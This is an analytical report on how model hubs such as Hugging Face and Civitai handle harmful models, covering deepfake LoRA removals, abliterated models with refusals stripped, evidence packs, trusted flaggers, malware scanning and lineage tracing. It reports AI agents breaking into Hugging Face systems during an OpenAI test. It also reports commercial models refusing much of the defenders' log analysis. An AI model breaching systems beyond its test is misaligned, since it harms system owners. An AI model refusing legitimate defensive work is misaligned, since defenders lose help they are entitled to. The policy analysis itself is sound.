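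Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the files behind CivArchive's links to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to just 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories had an empty model card or none, so reading the cards wouldn't have helped a moderator identify those models. But the moderator could have followed CivArchive's links, as any visitor can. Hugging Face went on storing copies of the models after Civitai removed them, so their survival is poor evidence that removal can't work.

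Wang and colleagues also describe a "mass migration" from Civitai after an earlier tightening of its rules, on 23 April 2025. Nearly four-fifths of the models in their collection that CivArchive added that month arrived the next day, which looks more like a bulk import than thousands of uploaders each deciding to move. New uploads of such models to Civitai hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May, so although people made backups, few seem to have left.

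### Whether abuse fell

Nobody seems to have published download counts for the same models before and after a hub removed them. Cui and colleagues come closest to measuring how many removed models remain available. Of the sexual models that people on the 4chan board found through the archive website, 63% had disappeared from their original hub at least once and could still be downloaded. The share of all removed models that remain available may be different, because the researchers counted only working links and people are most likely to use an archive for models that they can't get elsewhere.

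*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted on another 4chan board between June and November 2025. Mentions of models, LoRA files and other tools rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data begin after the ban, so they can't compare this with activity before it. The ban made things harder for at least some people. In July one user complained that since the ban people had had to make new celebrity models privately, and that he couldn't find models of two particular women. The guides that users shared linked to torrents of only 156 LoRA files, compared with the 50,000 that Civitai had deleted.

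The most careful attempt to measure the effect of a shutdown concerns forums, not model hubs. MrDeepFakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked at what happened on three other sites. For each one they estimated how many deepfake posts to expect without these events by combining other pornographic sections of the same site:

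expected posts in week t = w₁ × (posts in section 1) + w₂ × (posts in section 2) + …

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the combination followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the events. The estimated effect is the difference between actual and expected posts after the events.

| Site and section | Average weekly difference in posts |
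|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity mostly moved, but their figures suggest that something else also contributed to the growth on other sites. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts after about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that, and its rise began before either event. Better and cheaper AI tools are a likely cause, and the method can't remove their effect, because they would increase deepfake posts without increasing posts in the other sections. The study is good evidence that the closure and the new law did not stop the growth of deepfakes on these sites, but it doesn't show whether growth would have been faster without them.

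Civitai's ban came in the same period. Even if it worked as intended, it may have had little effect on totals like these, because much of the abuse no longer needs a model of a particular person. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 sexual images and videos from early 2026 and classified about 56% as showing people who were not celebrities. Current tools can work from a single photograph, so deleting every LoRA file of an actress does not stop a man from using a general image editor on a colleague's holiday picture.

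### Casual users, skilled attackers and states

People with little skill depend most on apps, so a hub can affect them most directly. If Hugging Face switches off a Space, whoever wants to restore it has to find and pay for another computer. Its visitors may still go elsewhere. Cui and colleagues note undressing services that charge as little as six cents an image, and Wang and colleagues found that one company, Runware, ran 3,928 of the models in their collection for paying customers. Closing one Space out of many probably achieves little. A filter across all the site's popular image editors would do more, because it would also remove the nearest substitutes.

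Casual users can also ask someone else to make images for them. On the board that Cui and colleagues studied, people posted a photograph and waited for a more skilled user to make the image, and some of these suppliers offered a menu of sexual scenes. A supplier who saved the models before a ban can keep serving people who never downloaded anything. But demand seems to exceed supply. Medeiros and colleagues identified 17,702 requests for images on the board they studied, and only 62 of them were fulfilled. Their software tended to miss relevant posts, so the true number of fulfilled requests is probably higher, but most requesters apparently received no image.

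Removing ready-made abliterated models could hinder would-be hackers who can't alter a model themselves, but only if Hugging Face removed nearly all of the thousands it hosts. Even then, these people would at most have to learn to use Heretic, a free tool for making such models. A skilled attacker probably keeps copies of the strongest base models anyway.

States need a hub even less. Hugging Face told NTIA that governments wanting to misuse AI would probably build their own systems. The company has an interest in saying so, and the claim fits the US or China better than a small country without an AI industry. But a small country's intelligence service could still download a model the day it came out and keep it.

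### The July 2026 breach

Removing capable models also harms defenders, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026, when AI agents broke into its systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the intrusion happened during a test of its own models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Their activity generated more than 17,000 recorded events.

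The security team sent the logs to leading commercial models to work out what had happened. According to Fortune (2026), these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from a criminal preparing one. The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

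This is a strong argument against a rule that removes models simply because they are good at hacking. Such a rule could easily have covered GLM-5.2, and it might have hurt defenders more than attackers, since an attacker can collect models in advance while a defender may start looking only after a break-in. Hugging Face advises companies to have a suitable model tested and ready before they need one.

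The incident is a much weaker argument for keeping every abliterated derivative, because the team used Z.AI's original release and did not need an altered version. The incident also does not show that safeguards on commercial models are a mistake, and Hugging Face explicitly declined to draw that conclusion.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the real problem was verification. If the company running the model could have confirmed that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems, it could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined, a non-profit, is promoting its own technical framework for this kind of check. Any such check would have to work during an emergency. OpenMined also points out that a company running a model for customers can be identified and held to account if something goes wrong.

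Some AI companies already make exceptions for approved defenders. Yadav (2026), in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, reports that Anthropic's programme covers roughly 150 organisations and that OpenAI invited Hugging Face into a similar one after the attack. He objects that a hospital in Nairobi or a payments system in Jakarta is unlikely to be invited. He wants countries to base their cyber defence on open models, though he accepts that these models also make attacks cheaper.

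### The case for openness and the replies to it

Defenders of openness have broader reasons to worry about removals. Hugging Face told NTIA that some research, such as measuring how much energy a model uses, is possible only with the weights. Having the weights also makes it cheaper to develop new tests, because researchers can run a model as often as they like. Outside scrutiny matters because a developer may play down its own model's faults. A company can also change a model on its servers without notice, which leaves researchers unable to repeat earlier experiments.

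Access to closed models is also uneven. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting it. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley questioned whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems.

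Most of these arguments support publishing good base models. They give a hub much less reason to host a particular derivative, especially one that a researcher could recreate in an afternoon. Hugging Face told NTIA that models designed for harm are best compared to malware, and that gating can give a wide range of researchers access without opening a model to everyone. As LLaMA showed, gated weights may soon leak, but gating still keeps out people who don't look for a leaked copy.

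The worry about concentrated power also applies to removals. Civitai's rule came partly from payment companies that its users didn't choose, and it covered every real person. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire. That is a good reason for hubs to publish narrow rules and explain their decisions, but it doesn't justify leaving up a model whose only evident purpose is abuse.

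Avijit Ghosh, who works on policy research at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do and whether it runs in an isolated environment. He is right about companies that want to use AI safely, but an attacker running a downloaded model chooses those permissions himself.

### When acting at a hub is likely to help

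Acting at a hub is most likely to help when the hub runs the app, the users have little skill and the app has few legitimate uses. A Space that digitally undresses people in photos meets all three conditions. Closing it deprives researchers and defenders of almost nothing and stops at least some people from acting on an impulse.

Cui and colleagues recommend that hubs focus on stopping harmful models before publication, because deleting the files comes too late once an archive has a copy. That is good advice when the upload makes the model's purpose obvious. When it doesn't, quick removal can still limit the number of copies, particularly if the model is obscure and no community is determined to save it.

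A removal also has to include close substitutes, because deleting one file achieves nothing if an identical copy remains in another repository. If Hugging Face had deleted the re-uploaded Civitai models and closed the accounts that kept adding them, the archivists would have needed a new place to store thousands of large files. They might have found one, but free, fast and reliable storage on that scale is hard to replace.

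The abliterated coding model with the neutral model card adds little risk while similar derivatives are on the same site. Removing it would probably prevent little harm, and little would be lost as long as defenders could still get the base model. Removal would do more good if the base model were far better at hacking than any other open model, its refusals were hard to remove, and this were the first version without them. Taking it down within hours might then keep it from many people who could not have made it themselves.

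## Proposals for shared reporting, review and appeal

A hub can take a dangerous model down within hours only if somebody analyses it quickly. Gorwa and Veale conclude that hubs can't analyse every model for every harm by themselves and shouldn't try, because the stakes are high and hubs are small compared with the big social networks. Some of the work will therefore have to move outside the company, though Gorwa and Veale still expect hubs to meet their legal responsibilities.

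Hugging Face is no longer so small. Estrada (2026), writing in Fortune, puts its annualised revenue at roughly $150 million. The 30 analysts in the earlier estimate would cost $9 million a year, about 6% of that. A better reason to involve outsiders is that they often know things the hub doesn't. For example, a woman can recognise her own face, and a company that has just had a break-in has the logs.

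The hub then has to decide whom to believe. Its staff save little work if they repeat every test in a complaint, but if they accept complaints unchecked, anyone who looks credible can get a competitor's model removed. Gorwa and Veale think it is unclear how much evidence a hub should require before acting, especially when checking that evidence takes scientific analysis.

### Evidence packs

As a first step, Gorwa and Veale suggest that hubs publish evidence packs, templates that set out what a complaint about a model must show. A pack would resemble a model card, but the person objecting to the model would fill it in. They describe the idea only briefly and supply no template.

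Packs could vary with the type of complaint. If courts decided that a model can itself infringe copyright by reproducing its training data, the pack could list the audit methods that would prove it. In a pack for licence complaints, complainants could state which clause the uploader broke and whether they issued the licence. Gorwa and Veale don't think Hugging Face should enforce other people's licences without a complaint, but the people who issue licences will complain anyway. Another pack could contain evidence of misuse away from the hub, such as an attacker's files or a police report.

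Complaints about malicious code in a model file are among the easiest to check, because a security team can load the file on an isolated machine and watch what it does. *I Don't Care How You Hide It*, a 2026 paper on detecting such files, reports that within two days of a complaint, Hugging Face removed a model that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. By contrast, *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some models for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities stayed up for months despite multiple removal requests, a delay that a better reporting form alone would not have prevented.

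Complaints about sexual models of private individuals are harder to check. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) considers a woman who suspects somebody trained a model on pictures of her and treats verifying her request as an open problem. Running the model to check could create the images she is trying to prevent. A pack for her should probably ask for a link and proof of identity and leave any testing to specialists.

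The closest existing tool to a shared system is a form for reporting faults in AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing forms, which had between 7 and 53 fields, and consulted 49 experts. People who report faults wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted detail. The FLARE-AI form therefore has six required fields and up to 30 in all, with later questions depending on the first answers. If a case involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and accepts no submission, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. For other cases, the software can send one report to several developers, security agencies and databases.

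One of FLARE-AI's lead authors works at Hugging Face, and several organisations have promised to connect their systems. But FLARE-AI is for reporting faults in deployed systems, not for requesting the removal of a file, and Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work. They have released a demo but no figures on its use. GitHub already requires extra information when somebody claims that software bypasses copy protection, and it publishes the notices with personal details removed. As of December 2026, no hub appears to have adopted an evidence pack for dangerous models.

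### A worked example

Suppose a security researcher complains about NightPick-27B, a hypothetical model whose page advertises it for cyberattacks. Her evidence pack might look like this:

| Field | What the complaint says | Where reviewers could disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | The weights closely match a named base model with its refusals removed | Whether the uploader also trained it on attack data |
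| Stated purpose | The card promises "silent network intrusion" | Whether this means crime or hired security testing |
| Test results | It broke into 12 of 40 test machines; the best free alternative broke into 11 | Whether it adds any risk |
| Reproducibility | She gives the file version, settings and prompts; a second laboratory got 10 of 40 | Whether a laboratory that used her tasks is independent |
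| Documented misuse | A company found the model's name in files an intruder left behind | Whether the model helped with the break-in |
| Legitimate uses | Four security firms say they use it | Whether the base model would serve them as well |
| Remedy sought | Removal of the model and all exact copies | Whether gating would be enough |

The lineage field may be hard to complete. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in the site's standard fields. The stated purpose field also has limits, because uploaders can disguise keywords in their listings, as Wang and colleagues found with image models.

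The test results look precise, but they can't establish that NightPick is better than the alternative. The success rates are 30% and 27.5%, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. Treating them as separate samples, the 95% margin of error on that difference is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40) ≈ 0.20,

or about 20 points. One reviewer might conclude that NightPick adds nothing to what criminals already have, while another might want the hub to remove both models. They would agree on the facts but not on what to compare the model with.

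A simple decision rule can help with the question of how much proof is enough. Let p be the probability that the complaint is right, H the harm that removal would prevent if it is, and L the loss to legitimate users if it is wrong. Removal is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means when

p > L / (H + L).

If H is five times L, the hub should act once it thinks the complaint is about 17% likely to be right. If similar models stay on the site, removing this one prevents much less harm, and if H falls to a quarter of L, the threshold rises to 80%. A temporary gate disrupts legitimate users less than removal does, so weaker evidence might justify it. Nobody can measure H and L precisely, and reviewers would argue about both. But the rule explains why a single standard of proof would not suit every complaint, and why the pack should state the remedy.

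An attacker could use a completed pack to learn which model to download and which prompts work, so a hub could not safely post it in a public thread, the way Hugging Face posts user reports. Longpre and colleagues similarly warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Keeping the sensitive parts confidential would reduce this risk but make it harder for the uploader to reply.

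Packs could also favour complainants with money. A large developer could commission excellent tests of a small rival's model and leave out the same tests of its own model. A government that disliked a satirical voice model could submit accurate evidence that it imitates a politician. Hubs could require complainants to disclose who paid for the tests, and could reject complaints about anything their rules allow, even when the evidence is accurate.

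### Trusted flaggers

Vetting complainants in advance can also save work. Under the DSA, national regulators accredit as trusted flaggers organisations that have expertise in a type of illegal content, are independent of platforms and report accurately. Platforms must handle trusted flaggers' reports first, but still decide what to do about each one. A regulator can suspend a flagger whose reports are poor.

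For *There is literally zero funding* (2026), Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin interviewed representatives of seven such organisations, out of 46 when they began recruiting and 56 by the time they wrote the paper. One organisation's application took six to seven months and more than 200 hours of work. The role brings no extra money, so people usually do it on top of other jobs. Seven volunteers may not be typical, and the researchers did not interview any platforms, but the lack of funding is a problem for a system that depends on expert work.

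Official status did not make reporting easy either. Meta accepted only 20 addresses at a time, and another platform accepted ten, through a link that expired after an hour. When one flagger cited specific laws, platforms replied that the content did not break their terms of service.

The DSA requires platforms to give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, but it exempts those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Hugging Face's revenue is far above that limit, so the duty probably applies to it already.

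The system covers only illegal content. A trusted flagger could report a Space that digitally undresses people, since the EU now bans such tools, but could not use its status against an abliterated coding model that is dangerous but legal. None of the seven organisations mentions AI models in its listed areas of work. One flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that it often struggled to judge legality when this depended on documents outside the content. A flagger relying on a model's test results would face the same difficulty.

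Public authorities can also become trusted flaggers, and Sekwenz and colleagues cite a legal scholar's warning that this risks "censorship-by-proxy". A group funded by competing companies that sell closed models might also qualify, because the rule requires independence only from platforms, though a regulator could still reject the group for lack of objectivity.

### Researcher access and outside fact-checkers

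The DSA gives approved researchers access to very large platforms' internal data. Applicants go through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens security or trade secrets. These rules do not apply to hubs with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

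Researchers can already download open weights, so at a hub they would mainly want records of complaints, removals and linked accounts. Hugging Face makes a lot of other data public. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) used its public interface to collect details of more than 1.1 million models, along with every comment on them. This data would not show how many victims had emailed the company or why staff had rejected a complaint.

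Access to internal records would need careful limits. A government could pay a researcher to find out who had downloaded a satirical model, and a competitor would value a list of another developer's customers. Most studies of enforcement need only totals or records with the names removed.

Some researchers also want protection from US copyright law, which restricts bypassing technical locks. GitHub's *Developer policy update* notes that a petition to exempt AI safety research failed in 2024 and that the next review is in 2027. The exemption would matter more for closed models, since researchers can download and study open weights without bypassing a lock.

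Alternatively, a hub could pay a laboratory to check a claim such as "this model writes working ransomware". The laboratory would report what the model can do, and the hub would decide whether to host it. Fact-checking on Facebook worked in a similar way. From 2016, Meta paid outside organisations to rate the accuracy of posts, then decided itself what to do about the false ones, usually showing them to fewer people.

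The platform can end the arrangement whenever it wants. In January 2025, after years of complaints about political bias, Meta announced that it was ending the programme in the US. A laboratory that relied on one hub for its income could lose that income in the same way, and might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the hub or its owner. No hub appears to have set up such a scheme.

### Appeals and GitHub's defence fund

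Some complaints will be wrong, so uploaders need a way to challenge them. GitHub restored youtube-dl after a public outcry and legal advice, but most developers have neither a famous project nor a lawyer. GitHub therefore created a $1 million fund to help developers contest claims that their software bypasses copy protection.

GitHub's *Standing up for developers* (2021) says that the fund would pay for a fellowship at a Stanford law clinic. When GitHub receives a claim that appears valid, it offers the developer free advice from the clinic, which is independent of the company. Plagiarism Today's *Understanding GitHub's New DMCA Defense Fellowship* describes the fellowship as a two-year post. Gorwa and Veale counted more than 40 cases between June 2021 and September 2023 in which GitHub had offered legal help, but could not tell whether anyone accepted.

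Formal counter-notices also require people to identify themselves, which exposes them to lawsuits and, in some cases, greater risks. The maker of the Xi Jinping singing model lived in China and could hardly have appealed safely under his own name.

GitHub received 645 circumvention claims in 2025, about ten times as many as in 2020, according to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*. The rise began in 2022, when GitHub added questions about circumvention to its complaint form and many more people ticked the box for it. An evidence pack with a box for "dangerous abilities" could similarly increase claims about them. GitHub has lawyers and engineers review circumvention claims, which is expensive, and leaves the software up if they can't tell whether a claim is valid.

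TorrentFreak's *GitHub* reports that in 2022 the company restored content after 36 valid counter-notices, one reversal and seven retractions. The low numbers could mean that most removals were justified or that few developers dared to appeal.

GitHub's policy of leaving doubtful software online makes sense for copyright, because a court can usually compensate the owner later. It makes less sense for an AI model suspected of reproducing a real woman's body, because nobody can recall the images people make while the hub is deciding. In such cases a hub could block access first and hear the appeal quickly.

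When a hub removes a model for safety reasons, US law gives the uploader no equivalent of a counter-notice. In the EU, platforms above the small-company limit must offer a free internal appeal. If that fails, the uploader can go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. People whose complaints the platform rejected can use the same process.

None of these bodies is likely to have a laboratory, so a defence fund for model uploaders might do more good by paying for tests than for lawyers. At $10,000 per independent retest, for example, $1 million would cover 100 appeals. The fund would need a way to turn away hopeless cases, because people who upload harmful material appeal too. One trusted flagger told Sekwenz and colleagues that platforms had removed some large accounts three times and were now restoring them again.

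### Public discussion of removals

Hugging Face let Kilcher defend GPT-4chan in a public thread, and GitHub narrowed its malware rule after users commented on a draft. Gorwa and Veale see some promise in this openness but doubt that a growing hub could debate every controversial removal.

Data from Choksi and colleagues support that doubt. Of 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024, only 8.5% had any comments or proposed edits. Where there was activity, it lasted about 43 days on average and involved about two people. Arguments about removals may well attract more people, since the study covered all kinds of discussion. But someone complaining about an obscure derivative would probably find nobody there except the uploader.

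Large groups did not last either, and their activity tended to fall more steeply over time. Choksi and colleagues describe "nomadic" communities that move to each new release, such as people who run models on Apple computers. A hub might therefore get better advice from a standing group on a subject, such as computer security, than from whoever is discussing one model.

The people in a thread also have their own interests. Users who were refused access to Meta's gated Llama 3 model complained on its page, and some directed others to re-uploaded copies. People in a thread about an uncensored model mostly want to use it, while those it might harm are unlikely to know the thread exists. A government or competitor could create dozens of accounts to make an objection look popular. Public comment works better for drafting general rules, as at GitHub, because the hub has time to weigh the arguments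 and doesn't have to count votes.

### Who would decide and who would pay

| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence packs | Hub staff | Complainants for tests, the hub for review | No known use for dangerous models |
| Trusted flaggers | A regulator accredits them; the hub decides on each report | The flaggers, from existing budgets | In force in the EU for illegal content |
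| Researcher data access | A regulator approves each request | Research funders, and the platform for supplying data | In force for very large platforms only |
| Outside checkers | The hub, after a laboratory's findings | The hub | None known at a hub |
| Appeals | The hub first, then a dispute body or court | Mostly the platform; GitHub's fund helps some developers | GitHub for copyright; EU law more widely |
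| Public discussion | Hub staff | Mostly unpaid users | Occasional, at Hugging Face and GitHub |

The hub makes the first decision about a model in each of these arrangements, and usually the last one too. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the hub will have a conflict of interest when it reviews its owner's models. Nvidia has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets on the site, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. Huang has said that Nvidia can help improve the hub's safety and model evaluation, but that would not remove the conflict.

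Gorwa and Veale call for wider structures for appeals and oversight. Hugging Face would most need them for complaints about models from its owner or its owner's competitors. It could send such complaints to an outside panel and agree in advance to follow the panel's decisions. Nvidia could pay for the panel without choosing its members, for example by committing several years of funding at the start.

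## Proposals for shared testing and tracing of models

An outside panel can rule only on models that somebody has complained about. Some harmful models never draw a complaint, for instance because the victim doesn't know which model was used against her. Several proposals would therefore have hubs, developers or governments look for dangerous models without waiting for a complaint. Hugging Face already scans model files for malicious code.

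### How security companies scan uploads for malicious code

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file in a repository each time somebody saves a change. If the scanner flags a file as unsafe, the hub warns visitors, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file.

Outside security companies check the files with their own software. JFrog's scanner looks for code inside a model file and analyses whether it could do harm, and visitors can see the result on the site, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for Protect AI says that the company scans all public repositories, and invites other security companies to take part. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Cisco has also worked with Hugging Face, and added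 detection of malicious model files to its free antivirus program, ClamAV.

These companies benefit from scanning models. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks suspicious files, expects its partnership with Hugging Face to expand its research into threats against AI models. The scan results also advertise the companies to millions of developers.

Malicious code is much easier to judge than a dual-use ability. A file that steals passwords is dangerous to everyone who loads it, and almost nobody has a good reason to publish one. A scanner only has to read the file, whereas an analyst has to run a coding model many times to learn how well it breaks into servers. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle whether to remove the model, because defenders can use the same ability. Hubs also have a stronger incentive to act on malicious code, because it harms their own users, who want protection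 from it, while a model that is good at hacking may harm a company that doesn't use the hub.

Scanners still raise many false alarms. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found that 9.3% contained files in pickle, a format that can carry malicious code. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of these files "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious. Most were object-detection models that used an ordinary programming function which attackers also use.

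PickleScan, a tool that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25%. Without the 21 files in the sample that Hugging Face had already flagged, the rate is about 23%. The researchers' own scanner did much better by having a language model judge whether each file's use of a suspicious function was normal. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless files and missed none of 92 malicious ones, though a sample of 92 can't rule out a true miss rate of around 3%.

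Even a line of code can be dual-use, and context can help show whether it is harmful. With a coding model, much of that context is what people do after downloading it, which scanners cannot detect. A hub could still let several outside laboratories post test results on a model's page, as security companies do now. But a warning that a model is unusually good at hacking would attract some people who want to misuse it, so the hub would have to decide which results to publish.

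### Tiered release

Testing for dangerous abilities can start before a developer publishes a model. In July 2025, three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed that the degree of access to a model should depend on how safe the developer can show its release to be. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes four outcomes but does not number them or draw exact lines between them.

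| Access | Who could use the model | When it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone | Most models, if a credible assessment finds the risk low |
| Verified download | Approved researchers who meet security standards | Models above a danger threshold that have clear scientific value |
| Sandbox | Researchers and developers, who never receive the weights | Experiments that don't require a copy of the model |
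| No release | Nobody outside the developer | Models that cannot be released safely |

The proposal does not specify what test result would move a model from one row to another. Özcan and colleagues want developers to produce evidence against specific threat scenarios and recommend presenting it in a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model to the evidence for them. For open release of a coding model, the main claim might be that the model adds little to what attackers can already do, even after somebody removes its refusals. The developer would then need to test a modified version and compare it with other available models. RAND's criteria for evaluating open-weight models could supply part of the standard for judging the results.

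Government AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods, perhaps with the evaluators that the EU's AI Office is recruiting. Özcan and colleagues also want specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure to have a permanent role. They compare a US National Academies report on AI and biological weapons with one from RAND. Both found that the AI systems of the time could not fully automate making a biological weapon, but RAND's report was considerably more urgent. The Academies concentrated on specialised design tools, while RAND mainly tested general language models. Two competent panels could therefore assign the same model to different tiers if they started from different threats.

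The verified tier would resemble medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved researchers. It would also resemble the arrangement under which Meta released LLaMA, whose weights leaked in about a week. In an opinion piece for Transformer, Özcan and colleagues accept that applying the medical model to AI "would require careful new design".

Some technical methods could let outsiders use a model without giving them a complete copy. Casper and colleagues describe split deployment, in which the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The two machines must exchange data for every piece of text the model generates, which slows the model down. Nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the hidden layers. Another method encrypts the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has also encrypted. Existing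 software can do this in practice only for models with tens of millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the 27-billion-weight models that people now run at home.

Tiered release would be most useful for a powerful new base model whose developer wants to cooperate. It can't stop someone from abliterating an openly released model (removing its trained refusals) the next day, so the assessors would have to treat the abliterated version as part of the release. Because no shared standard exists, a developer who dislikes the assessors' conclusion can publish anyway, or a competitor can publish an equally capable model without consulting them.

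### How far restrictions travel from parent to child

A finding about a base model helps a hub only if its staff can tell which uploads descend from that model. Descendants can inherit weaknesses as well as abilities. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that attack prompts designed on a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than those designed on unrelated models.

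The largest study of how information passes down these family trees concerns licences. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected data on 2,142,823 public Hugging Face repositories in October 2025. They extracted 1,033,781 parent-child links from tags, model cards and repository names. They then picked out 1,916 models with no recorded parent and with licences that forbade certain harmful uses, and followed 133,812 of their descendants for up to ten steps.

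At each step they checked whether the descendant's public documents still showed such restrictions. The share fell by half every 1.31 steps:

share after h steps ≈ 0.5^(h / 1.31).

On this curve, about 59% of child models still show a restriction, as do 35% of grandchildren and fewer than 3% of models seven steps down. Fine-tuning a model copies its abilities automatically, but the licence terms are passed on only if each new uploader repeats them.

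Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could work out from public documents whether any restrictions applied to a model. This was possible for only 38% of models after one step, more than half at some of the next few steps, and 9% at the seventh. They call the point where the share falls to 20% or less the "governance horizon", and found it at seven steps. With a threshold of 40%, the horizon would have been one step.

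For comparison, they looked at PyPI, the main library of Python software packages, where packages list the other packages they need in a machine-readable form. Licence restrictions also weakened there over the first two steps, but then levelled off. The two measures differ, so the comparison is suggestive rather than a direct test, but it fits the explanation that the trouble on Hugging Face comes from relying on people to copy text.

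The researchers then simulated three fixes. Two of them let models with no stated licence inherit terms from their ancestors, and neither moved the horizon appreciably until the platform applied the rule to well over half of the unlabelled models. Many family trees have no stated terms to inherit. The third fix required a declaration for every model and treated a model as restricted if no ancestor had stated any terms. Applied to 75% of unlabelled models, it moved the horizon to about 20 steps on average. Part of that gain is nominal, because a default label gives an auditor an answer without showing that anyone intended the restriction.

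A safety finding could be passed on to derived models more reliably than a licence, because uploaders would not have to repeat it. If AISI reported that a base model was dangerous once its refusals were removed, Hugging Face could record this centrally and alert its own reviewers to every declared descendant. The system would fail where the links between models are missing, which is common. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of models on the hub name no parent.

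### Finding a model's parents from its weights

Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool that infers a model's parents from its weights. It takes small samples of weights from the same positions in two models and scores how closely they match, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relationship. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this score with other measurements of the weights. For a 7-billion-weight model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of all 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes without a graphics chip.

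At that speed, checking 3 million models would take 100,000 hours of computing, or about six weeks on 100 ordinary computers. Larger models might take longer, but this still takes far less computing than testing what each model can do.

The tool can also estimate the recipe of a merged model. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are samples from three possible parents, the merged model's sample y should be close to

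y ≈ a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃, where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1.

The maker of a model called Monarch-7B had published the proportions of its three parent models as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. Someone must first supply a list of candidate parents, and a wrong list gives a misleading result.

In a test on real models, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives it scored and made no false match in 107 wrong pairings. Bin Adil and Aamir say this means only "no errors at this scale". If the tool identified the wrong parent for one in a thousand of 3 million models, it would mislabel 3,000.

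Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed another method that needs only the weights. Its scores did not change when they disguised a model's weights without altering its behaviour, and it correctly sorted ten public models into three related to LLaMA 2 and seven unrelated to it. Neither method can link a model to the one whose answers it was trained on, because the two share no weights. A small model trained on a dangerous model's answers would therefore not trigger the alert.

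A wrong match can also do harm. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving one of its models from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 between some of the two models' weights. Huawei denied it, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to withhold a verdict when the evidence is unclear, and published the data so that others can check it. A hub should probably use a match to decide which models to test first, since ancestry alone doesn't show what later training added or removed.

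### Matching model cards, use policies and licences

Better documentation would make models easier to trace. In a position paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Chae and colleagues studied the 500 most-downloaded models. They found a licence for 425, but an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, for only 106.

A model's licence and its developer's usage policy can contradict each other. About 61% of the models in the sample had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0, which allow use for any purpose. If the developer of such a model also publishes a policy against hacking, a court may well find that the licence prevails. Alibaba does this with its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample. Its usage policy is on a website, and the models' cards and licences don't mention it.

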